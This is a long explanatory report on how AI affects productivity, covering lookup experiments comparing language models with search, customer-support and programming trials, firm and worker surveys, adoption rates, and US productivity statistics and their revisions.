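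A small group of dedicated editors does most of the work on Wikipedia, so it can stay good even with fewer visits. But editors and donors start out as readers, so fewer visits could eventually reduce both. Several AI companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, now pay the Wikimedia Foundation for fast access to its articles, which can replace some of the donations but does not by itself bring in new volunteers.

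The loss probably matters less to AI developers in programming than it first appears, because they can train models on official documentation, the results of running code, and their own users' conversations. But those conversations are private, so when a programmer fixes a new fault with a chatbot's help, the answer no longer appears on a public page where other people and competing developers can find it.

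Facts about the world are harder to replace because someone has to record them first. Running a program cannot establish when a museum in Murcia reopened, for example. The Spanish experiment had its largest effects on the shortest pages, so losing contributors would probably do the most harm to subjects and languages that already have few.

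## How language models compare with search on the same tasks, and what firms get from the time saved

People can look things up with either a language model or a search engine, so researchers can assign them one or the other and compare the results, much as the Michigan experiment compared the web with the library. People usually finish sooner with a language model, but they check their answers less. Productivity depends less on lookups than on how AI affects whole tasks and what happens to the time it saves.

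### Choosing between two cars

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 Americans to choose between pairs of SUVs for an imaginary delivery service. The better SUV in each pair was the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Each person compared five pairs, using either a search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

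| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per decision | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Right choices, four ordinary pairs | 92% | 95% |
| Right choices, one pair the model often got wrong | 93% | 47% |

In the last pair, the model often gave one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made a large car look tiny. Nobody who saw the wrong figure asked about it again. Afterwards, model users and search users rated their results as equally reliable.

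The language model cut the time by about half, saving 1.8 minutes. The web had cut it by two-thirds compared with the library, from 22 minutes to 7, a far more valuable saving of 15 minutes.

Whether the faster tool is better depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose one question in ten is like the last pair of cars. Over a hundred questions, the model saves 180 minutes and leads to about 4.6 more wrong choices, or one for every 39 minutes saved. That is worthwhile when choosing a film but clearly not when buying a car.

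In a second experiment with 120 people, the tool marked a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult pair, the share of correct choices rose from 26% to 53%, because more people noticed the red measurements and asked again. Also marking the more certain measurements in green raised the share to 58%. But the researchers had set up the task so that most of the model's mistakes would have low probabilities, and a confident mistake would have appeared in green.

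GPT-3.5 is obsolete, and current models make far fewer mistakes of this kind. The finding that people rarely question a fluent answer may remain true for longer, although the participants had little reason to be careful because they earned the same few dollars whatever they chose.

### Advice for a friend

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) describes seven experiments with 10,462 people on how deeply people learn with each tool. Participants read about a topic using web search or a language model, then wrote advice for a friend. Those who had used the model reported shallower knowledge. In one experiment, 1,501 people read the advice without knowing which tool the writers had used. According to infoDOCKET (2025), these readers found the advice based on a language model less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing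 to follow it.

Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* adds that the result held when both groups got identical facts, so model errors cannot explain it. Melumad and Yun think people learn by opening several sources and working out for themselves how the sources fit together, and that a summary lets them skip this work.

PsyPost points out that the participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. It is also unclear how much the result matters at work. A manager who needs one figure for a meeting has no reason to learn the subject, and someone who has to write advice can ask the model for a draft. The loss is more serious for trainees, who need the knowledge later to judge work done by other people or by a model.

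### Students with GPT-5.3, Bing or both

*Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* (Ma, Yue and Li, 2026) reports a newer trial with 96 students at a vocational college. The students had to sort out conflicting information about after-sales rules in online shopping and then solve a similar problem. The researchers told all the students to check their answers.

| | GPT-5.3 only | Bing only | Both |
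|---|---|---|---|
| Time for both problems | 24.2 minutes | 29.1 minutes | 26.8 minutes |
| Score on the first problem | 78 | 81 | 84 |
| Score on the second problem | 77 | 82 | 87 |
| Tried to check a claim against a second source | 25% | 69% | 78% |
| Copied AI text directly | 44% | 0% | 13% |

Students with only GPT-5.3 trusted their tool most and had the lowest average scores, though the difference from the Bing group could be due to chance. Students with both tools did better than the GPT-5.3 group on both problems and better than the Bing group on the second. The trial used ordinary ChatGPT answers with no planted errors, so it is better evidence about how much people check answers than about how much mistakes harm their work.

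Some of the gap comes from the study's design, because scores included the quality of sources and students in the GPT-5.3 group were not allowed to open web pages. The reported times are also odd, since students had at most 30 minutes and the Bing group averaged 29.1 with a standard deviation of 4.1. This is possible only if nearly everyone used all the time and one or two students finished within a few minutes.

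Still, it seems sensible to get a first answer from a language model and check it with a search engine, which took less than three minutes longer than using the model alone. Ma and colleagues had to instruct participants explicitly to get that much checking, so people who have both tools at work may well check less.

The researchers also checked their screen recordings to make sure that Bing had not displayed any AI-written answers. Outside a laboratory, search engines and language models are increasingly hard to separate. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis in which as many as 68% of American Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to another website, presumably often because the results page already contained an answer.

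Faster answers alone cannot add much to productivity. At the rough 2010 rate of one work question every two days, cutting 1.8 minutes from each question saves less than a minute a day. Even at ten questions a day, the saving would be only 18 minutes, or just under 4% of an eight-hour day. Larger gains have to come from work that search engines could not do.

### Customer support and programming

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents who got an AI assistant at different times. With the assistant, they resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' 2023 working paper put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novices at 34%. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

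New agents probably gained the most because the assistant suggested what an experienced colleague would have said. In that respect it worked like a reference tool, except that the agents did not have to know what to look up.

When agents solve 15% more problems an hour, their firm may not get 15% more output, because customers don't have more problems when agents work faster. If the number of calls stays the same, the firm needs 13% fewer hours to answer them. It can employ fewer agents, shorten the queue or give the agents other work, and only some of these choices raise measured productivity.

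Programming trials have had less consistent results. In METR's trial from February to June 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, but the tools they used are now out of date. METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, again deciding at random whether they could use AI on each task. The 10 programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and the 47 new ones took 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero.

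METR thinks these figures are probably too low. It had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves half an hour on eight of them and nine hours on the other two. The total saving is 22 hours out of 100, but if the programmer keeps the two best tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of only 5%. (The 22% may in turn be too high, since the programmer might never have bothered with those two tasks before AI made them quick.)

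Surveys avoid this problem, but people may misjudge how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's trial covered the first of those months, and its programmers were slower with AI. The trial involved different people and measured speed rather than value, but the contrast is a reason to doubt the survey answers. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier gap between impressions and measurements, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

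### Four ways to lose the time saved

If a programmer finishes a day's work by lunchtime, the firm does not automatically sell more software. Somebody has to check the work, and colleagues still have to do their part. The programmer may also take the afternoon more slowly, or customers may not want any more software. Researchers have found signs of all four:

- Checking: in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 people in software development, 78% said they had more proposed code changes to review since AI-written ones became common.
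- Waiting for others: Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that AI agents working alongside a programmer raised the number of proposed changes by 65% but releases of finished software by only 20%.
- Slack: Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, found almost no correlation between how much time Korean workers saved with AI and how much more they produced.
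- Weak demand: developers have launched more new apps since mid-2025, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in the total use of new apps during their first three months.

### One company's order to double output

In June 2025 the technology chief of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by the number of pull requests accepted per engineer each month. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

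The company came close to its target only in the tenth month. The order itself changed little at first. A developer who started using AI made about 12% more pull requests straight away, and the gain grew with months of practice. After allowing for changes that affected everyone, He and colleagues attribute roughly a 50% increase to AI. The rest of the doubling may have had other causes.

Developers could game a target like this by splitting one change into two. However, He and colleagues found that the new pull requests were larger than before, and that a higher share of them added features or fixed bugs. Developers also worked more days, which explains at most a fifth of the increase. The gain was larger in repositories started since 2022 and nearly absent in the oldest ones, much as electric motors did little for factories designed around steam.

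The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment, and automated reviews soon covered more changes than human reviews. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, but some faults take longer to surface than the study lasted.

A simple example shows why reviewing becomes the limit. Suppose a team has 30 hours a week, and each change takes 5 hours to write and 1 hour to review:

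| | Hours per change | Changes a week | Share of time spent reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6 | 5 | 17% |
| AI cuts writing to 2 hours | 3 | 10 | 33% |
| The same, but a careful review takes 2 hours | 4 | 7.5 | 50% |

The team doubles its output if it reviews AI-written code as quickly as it reviewed its own. If that code needs more careful review, as Frey's argument about verification implies, the gain falls by half. The company in the study avoided much of this extra work by letting software do more of the reviewing. This is the kind of reorganisation that, according to the late-gains view, firms have to make. It took ten months at a company that already favoured AI and did not limit how much its developers used it.

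### Seventeen times as much code

Demirer and colleagues looked at what happens after the code is written. They combined public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who was using AI tools. They compared more than 100,000 developers with similar ones from a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone until they finish. For developers who adopted all three, the estimates are as follows:

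| Stage | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with the same weak-links idea that Jones and Tonetti apply to the whole economy. Here each stage combines what the previous one produced with human effort, and they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, half the value in the earlier example. If the two inputs count equally, the formula for one stage is:

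output = (½ ÷ input from the previous stage³ + ½ ÷ human effort³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and human effort stays the same, the next stage produces only 21% more, and the stage after that produces 9% more. Even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26%. To finish much more software, a firm has to speed up the later stages too, for example with agents that can review and test code.

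These estimates could be too high or too low. Each new version of a program counts as one release, so a developer who puts twice as many features into each release appears no more productive. The estimates also leave out most of the software that firms write for their own use.

On the other hand, the estimated gains at the coding stage may be too high, because people often take up a new tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on recent activity to reduce this problem, but other methods still give smaller gains. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI wrote 30% of the Python functions that American programmers contributed at the end of 2024. That much use raised a programmer's commits by only 2.4%. The paper also cites a field experiment in which commits rose by about 14%, whereas Demirer and colleagues put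 the gain from autocomplete alone at around 40%.

The app figures are hard to interpret. Demirer and colleagues found that a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience, measured by downloads or ratings. The additional apps may be bad, or people may need longer than three months to discover the good ones. People also have limited time for apps, so total use could stay flat even if the apps were getting better. But if AI makes apps cheap to produce and few people want more of them, much of the additional coding has little economic value.

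### Spare time in Korea and new tasks in Denmark

Most workers don't write software, and their savings are smaller. Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week saved 3.8% of their working time, about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%. Data analysis became about 12% faster, while a few tasks, such as dealing with customer complaints, took longer. About half the users saved almost no time.

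Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure during working hours, which benefits them but will not appear in productivity statistics. However, the near-zero correlation (0.008) between time saved and extra output is weaker evidence for this conclusion than it seems. Workers who do the same job in less time report a saving but no extra output, while those who do more in the same time report the reverse. If both kinds of worker are common, the correlation can be zero even though AI has made everyone more productive. People also find it hard to judge whether they now produce 105% or 110% of what they did before, and errors in these estimates push any correlation towards zero.

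Danish workers gave a different account. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 people in 11 occupations, including teachers, lawyers and software developers, at the end of 2024. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some of the difference from the Korean findings may come from the method. Suh and Oh inferred leisure from shorter active working time without matching output, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard asked people directly, and workers are often reluctant to report taking longer breaks.

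Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. Of the new AI-related tasks, 35% involved reviewing AI output and making sure that its use follows the rules, and another 26% involved fitting AI into the workplace. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% had new work because of AI, mostly dealing with students who used it, so the time students save can create work for teachers.

Humlum and Vestergaard then linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024. Chatbot users' pay and hours had changed no differently from those of similar non-users, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%. The same was true of people who used chatbots every day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots hired and dismissed people at the same rate as other workplaces. Fewer young people were working in the exposed occupations, as in the United States, but the employers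 that had adopted AI did not cause the decline.

These results count against claims that chatbots had already replaced many workers by the end of 2024. They are much weaker evidence about output, because higher productivity doesn't have to raise workers' pay. An earlier version of Humlum and Vestergaard's study estimated an average time saving of 3%. If all of that became extra output and workers received a tenth of its value, their pay would rise by 0.3%, far too little for the study to detect. The rest would go to employers or customers, but the researchers had no company accounts from after 2022 to check for it. A survey of about 6,000 executives adds a little evidence on output, since they also reported wide use of AI and little effect on productivity so far.

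The Danish survey also found that some employers were making the complementary investments that the productivity J-curve requires. Where employers did nothing about chatbots, 7% of workers used them daily. Where employers encouraged their use, bought a company version and provided training, 28% did, and 19% of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Humlum and Vestergaard think that some firms may be at the bottom of the J-curve, where the investment has not yet raised measured productivity. Their records end before the coding agents that helped one company nearly double its pull requests, so they provide little evidence of how much productivity at those firms has risen since.

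## How fast and how deeply AI is being adopted, and what national statistics show

The Danish pay records stop at the end of 2024, but surveys of AI use and figures for national output run well into 2026. Americans have taken up generative AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet, but they still use it in only about one working hour in twenty. Economists disagree about whether it has affected national productivity.

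### Three years after launch

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans about generative AI every quarter since 2024. Their tracker, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), measures the share of adults aged 18 to 64 who use it at work or at home. That share rose from 45% in the third quarter of 2024 to 56% in late 2025 and 62% in the second quarter of 2026.

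The table compares AI adoption with that of the personal computer and the internet, measured from the first mass-market version of each technology. The figures for the two older technologies are rounded.

| Technology | Clock starts | Share of American adults using it three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 1981, IBM PC | about 20% |
| Internet | 1995, opening to commercial traffic | about 30% |
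| Generative AI | 2022, ChatGPT | 56% |

Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, also find that AI has spread faster than the personal computer and the internet did at comparable stages. The gap is wider when adoption is measured from each technology's invention. Only a small minority of Americans used a personal computer in 1982, nine years after its invention, or the internet in 1992, nine years after its own.

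But a chatbot is much easier to start using. The basic IBM PC cost $1,565, and an internet user in 1995 needed a computer, a modem and usually a monthly subscription. ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. If someone thinks a new tool has a one in ten chance of being worth $500 to them, the expected benefit is $50. That easily justifies spending ten minutes on a free chatbot, but is far too little to justify buying the computer. Fast adoption therefore shows that AI is easy to try, and is rather weak evidence of how much it is worth.

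New technologies were spreading faster long before AI. In 2010 the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a technology arrived 45 years after its invention, and newer technologies arrived sooner. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer and reached much of the world almost at once. However, Comin and Hobijn measured only the time until a technology arrived in a country. Comin and Mestieri found that countries can catch up in how soon they get new technologies and still fall behind in how intensively they use them.

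### From 62% of adults to 5% of working hours

Survey estimates of AI use at work vary widely depending on who is asked. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites Census Bureau data showing that 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (NBER, 2026), which draws on a survey of senior executives, reports that 78% of American firms were using it. A Gallup poll of 23,717 employees, described in Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work*, counted anyone who used AI in their job at all. TechInformed cites the St. Louis Fed's figures for workers and for working hours.

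| Measure | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI for any purpose | Second quarter of 2026 | 62% |
| Firms using AI, according to executives | November 2025 to January 2026 | 78% |
| Firms using AI, according to the Census Bureau | End of 2025 | 18% |
| Employees who use AI at work at all | February 2026 | 50% |
| Workers who use AI on the job | January and February 2026 | 43% |
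| Employees who use AI daily or weekly | February 2026 | 28% |
| Share of all working hours spent using AI | January and February 2026 | 5.2% |

Firm size may explain part of the gap between the two figures for firms. Suppose a town has nine shops of five workers each and one insurance company with 55. If only the insurer uses AI, 10% of the town's firms use it, but 55% of its workers have an employer that does. A survey that gives every firm equal weight will mostly describe small businesses. The wording of the survey question also matters, because an executive may say the firm uses AI after seeing a few employees use ChatGPT.

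The last row, which puts AI use at 5.2% of working hours, matters most for productivity. That figure is towards the top of the 1 to 7% range that Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) had estimated earlier. If 43% of workers account for all of those hours, they use AI for an average of about 12% of the week, or about five hours out of forty.

Many people who say they use AI at work don't use it often. In the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), 24% of those who used AI at work had used it every day of the previous week, 46% on at least one day but not every day, and 30% not at all. Among those who had used it that week, a quarter said it saved them less than an hour and 31% one to two hours.

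Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, add up such answers for the whole workforce and estimate that AI saved 2.2% of all working hours in the first quarter of 2026, up from 1.6% a year earlier. Since workers used AI for 5.2% of their hours, each hour of use saved about 25 minutes by these estimates. If workers had turned all the extra time saved into output, AI would have added roughly half a percentage point to productivity growth that year. The actual contribution is probably smaller, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and may spend some of the saved time on longer breaks.

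### What executives report

Executives report that AI has had very little effect on productivity so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The executives used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Of those surveyed, 89% said that AI had not changed their firm's labour productivity over the previous three years, and the estimated average gain was 0.29%.

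They expect much more from the next three years:

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Executives, four countries | Executives, US | Employees, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | +1.4% | +2.3% | +0.9% |
| Employment at their firm | −0.7% | −1.2% | +0.5% |

A gain of 1.4% over three years is just under half a percentage point a year, nearly seven times Acemoglu's estimate and about two-thirds of Aghion and Bunel's. Executives have no special ability to predict the future, and many are paying for AI and hoping it works. They also expect the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to about 75%, so nearly all the gain they predict would have to come from firms that already use it.

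*What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026) summarises another survey, of nearly 750 American financial executives. Judging by revenue, AI raised output per worker in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services, but the executives believed the gains were substantially larger. They may have been too optimistic, or the extra revenue may not have arrived yet.

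Imas also describes a study of more than 12,000 European firms, in which adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average. The study compares adopters with other firms using data from 2019 to 2024, so some of the AI was older than ChatGPT. Firms that spent more on training and software gained more from AI, as the late-gains view predicts.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, has a plausible explanation for why so few executives see any effect from AI. Quoted in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, a Chinese news report (Feng, 2026), he divides firms into three groups. Some are less productive for now because they are paying people to work out how to use AI. Most have not applied it on any scale. Perhaps 10% have found out how to use it and are gaining a lot. The average across all three would be close to zero even if the third group had doubled its output per hour in a few departments.

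### Use inside companies that already have AI

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's own records to study customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, the company's product for large organisations. The amount of text the product generated for them grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that were already customers in June 2025, it grew nearly fourfold, which accounts for about half of the total growth.

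Use began growing faster in early 2026 among all customers, no matter when they had signed up. This suggests a shared cause, such as better models, rather than each firm slowly learning to use the product. But the amount of text is a crude measure, because a model can write longer answers without doing more useful work.

Among American public companies, AI adopters were much larger than non-adopters, with a median of 2,934 employees compared with 424. They had also spent more per employee on administration, marketing and research over the years, which Chatterji and colleagues see as a sign that AI depends on capabilities a firm has already built. Firms with higher revenue per worker were also more likely to adopt AI, so researchers who find that AI users are more productive will have to show that they weren't already more productive before adopting it.

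The records also show that many employees ask for an overview of a topic in a given week, which resembles looking something up, but these requests make up a fairly small share of messages. Technical writing, other technical work and drafting messages account for much more.

The economist Nicholas Bloom, who worked on the executive survey, points out that AI has spread in an unusual order. Gao (2026) reports in *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率？* that Bloom finds people use AI more often outside work than at work, and that small firms and the self-employed are adopting it faster than large firms. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Bloom's own survey, in which larger firms were more likely to use AI. Both could be true if the self-employed, whom a survey of executives would mostly miss, are especially quick to adopt it.

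### Output per hour since the pandemic

Output per hour in American business outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). The middle column of the table shows how fast productivity would grow if each quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Its last entry comes from Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), and the earlier rows come from BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in September.

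| Quarter | Growth in the quarter, annual rate | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | −0.9% | 2.0% |
| 2025, second | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 2025, third | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| 2025, fourth | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 2026, first | 0.8% | 2.9% |
| 2026, second | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| 2026, third | 3.6% | 2.1% |

Quarterly productivity figures vary enough to support opposing claims about AI, so longer averages are more useful. Productivity grew by 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to the middle of 2026, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. An extra 0.6 percentage points a year for six and a half years makes output per hour about 4% higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. But 2.1% is also the average since 1947, so growth has only returned to normal after an unusually poor decade.

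### How much of the pickup is due to AI

In February 2026, Imas reports, Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* that faster productivity growth was now visible in American data, and he gave AI much of the credit. He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the past decade, and suggested that firms were starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI, as in the later part of the J-curve. Furman had been sceptical but came round to this view in March.

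People who agree that AI has contributed may still think its contribution is small. By July, Furman estimated that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, roughly an eighth of the 4%. He expects annual growth to reach about 2.5%, which would be good by historical standards but far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley imagine.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity appears small so far. They think the pickup in productivity probably reflects causes that were at work before generative AI spread, but that AI is still likely to have large and lasting effects.

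The timing supports them, because Syverson dates the faster growth from the middle of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out and well before firms were spending heavily on AI. Americans had also been changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates since the pandemic, which may have moved people into more productive work. AI could have taken over as a cause later, and Syverson thinks that becomes more plausible the longer the fast growth lasts.

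Bloom would not expect AI to have had much effect on the wider economy yet. ChatGPT is four years old, and he notes that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet all had almost no effect in their first five years.

### Revisions

Part of this argument is about figures for output and hours that statisticians have since revised, as they do when better records come in. They estimate employment each month from a survey of employers, and once a year they check the estimate against much fuller records. In early 2026 this check lowered the estimate by about 403,000 jobs, or about 0.25% of all payroll jobs. If hours fall in proportion and output stays the same, measured productivity is about 0.25% higher.

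This revision helped to persuade people that AI was having an effect. BLS cut its figures for hours worked from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and left output alone, which raised average growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. (Slow growth in early 2026 has since brought the average back down to 2.1%.)

Other revisions were downward. The first estimate of productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 was 2.8%, but by September it was 1.6%. Brynjolfsson's article relied partly on figures showing GDP growth of 3.7% in that quarter, whereas BLS now puts the growth of business output at 1.3%. BLS puts productivity growth at 2.1% for 2025 as a whole, or 2.5% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, both lower than Brynjolfsson's 2.7%.

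Even the newest figures don't quite fit together. Combining the 3.6% for the third quarter of 2026 with September's figures for the previous three quarters gives growth of about 1.8% over the year, but BLS reports 2.1%. BLS must have revised some of the earlier quarters since September. A revision of 0.3 points is larger than the effect many economists expect AI to have in a year.

### Booms and slumps

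Productivity also rises and falls with the economy. When sales drop, many firms keep staff they expect to need later, so output per hour falls even though workers are as skilled as before. When sales recover, the same staff produce more and productivity jumps.

Suppose productivity has a steady growth trend of 1.5% a year. It starts at 100 in a boom, falls to 98 in a slump two years later, and reaches 109.3 in the next boom four years after that. Someone who measures from the slump will find growth of 2.8% a year and may conclude that the trend has risen. Measuring from one boom to the next gives the true trend of 1.5%.

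Furman measures productivity growth from the end of 2019, just before the pandemic, to the end of 2025. On the figures available in March 2026, it averaged 2.2% a year, the fastest since 1973 apart from the dotcom boom. This is a sensible way to treat the pandemic, but it assumes that the economy was about as busy on both dates, which is hard to check because people usually recognise a business-cycle peak only after it has passed. Furman also compares productivity with the Congressional Budget Office's forecast from January 2020. The level of productivity was 2.2% higher than forecast, which adds less than 0.4 percentage points to growth each year, so the surprise is smaller than the comparison with the 2010s suggests.

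### Data centres in the accounts

Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, doubts that AI explains the growth at all. Feng reports Mihov's calculation that labour productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity. Mihov also found that total factor productivity was falling in 2026, though that figure covers only a few weak months before the stronger third quarter. His findings fit the adjusted measure that Luck cites, which barely grew in the year to early 2026.

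On Mihov's figures, the growth in output per hour must have come from workers having more capital or more skills. AI companies have been buying capital. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle invested $412 billion in 2025, or 1.31% of American GDP, according to TechInformed.

This spending can affect the productivity figures before AI makes any office worker faster. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. GDP counts the $10 billion as investment and subtracts the $6 billion as imports, so it rises by $4 billion. If the firms that supply this $4 billion produce more per hour than the average business, national output per hour rises slightly while the building work lasts.

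The finished data centre then adds to the capital stock. Computers lose their value quickly, so a company might need to earn 30% a year on them to cover replacement and interest. If all of the $412 billion were new equipment in the United States and earned that much, it would raise output by about 0.4%. The actual effect must be lower, because some of the money went abroad, some replaced old machines, and much of the equipment isn't earning that return yet. Still, even 0.2 points in a single year would be a sizeable part of the recent pickup. It would show that AI companies had sold a lot of computing, but not that their customers had become more productive.

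Investment on this scale is too recent to explain why growth picked up in 2022. It also complicates the price figures that statisticians use to calculate real output. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because the software now includes AI. If statisticians count a price rise that reflects better software as inflation, they will underestimate how much output has grown.

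### How big an effect would have to be

It is possible to estimate roughly how large an AI effect would have to be before anyone could see it in the national figures. Suppose that productivity growth in a typical year is about one percentage point above or below its trend, purely because of normal ups and downs. That is a mild assumption, as the swings during the pandemic were much bigger. Averaging over several years cancels some of the noise. By the usual statistical standard, a change in growth stands out when:

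extra growth per year > 2 percentage points ÷ √(number of years)

| Source of the estimate | Extra growth, points a year | Years before it stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | about 800 |
| Executives' expectations | 0.47 | 18 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 | 9 |
| A repeat of 1995 to 2004 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Agents halve the cost of a tenth of output in three years | 1.6 | 2 |

The effect also has to last that long. If AI spreads over ten years and growth then returns to normal, AI has to add more than 0.6 percentage points a year, or over 6% in total, to stand out by the end. This test would never detect a total gain of 5%, even though such a gain would be worth well over a trillion dollars a year to the American economy.

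The pickup in productivity growth that economists are trying to explain does not pass the test either. Over six and a half years, extra growth has to exceed 0.8 percentage points a year, and the actual figure is 0.6. The test is also too easy, because the 1.5% growth rate before 2019 is an average of a few noisy years. Allowing for that raises the threshold to about one percentage point. These thresholds are rough, because some noise cancels faster than the formula assumes, as when the pandemic's jump in productivity reversed within two years. Still, it is quite possible that much of the faster growth since 2019 is luck.

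### Comparing industries

Even if national totals showed a clear pickup in productivity growth, they could not identify its cause. Comparing industries is more promising because some use AI far more than others. Syverson calculated how much each sector added to national productivity growth in 2019–25 and subtracted what it had added in 2007–19. On average, the change was larger in sectors that used more AI in 2025, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

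Retail is the main reason the relationship between AI use and faster productivity growth is not stronger. Productivity growth in retail sped up a great deal, although few retailers use AI. Without retail, the relationship is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance, but Syverson admits that dropping an inconvenient sector is risky. The period also includes nearly three years before ChatGPT was released. If software companies did well in 2020 because so many people were working from home, their gains would still be counted as evidence for AI.

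*A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, reports a similar result. A few industries account for most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but AI use explains little of the national pickup in productivity growth.

The clearest sign is in the information sector, which includes software, publishing and telecommunications. Since generative AI appeared, the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual and much faster than the rest of the economy's, according to the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). People who expect early gains from AI would look here first, since programmers have had the best tools for longest. But the sector is small. If output per hour grows five percentage points faster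 in a sector that produces a twentieth of the economy's output, national productivity grows only 0.25 percentage points faster. By the formula above, that difference would take 64 years to stand out.
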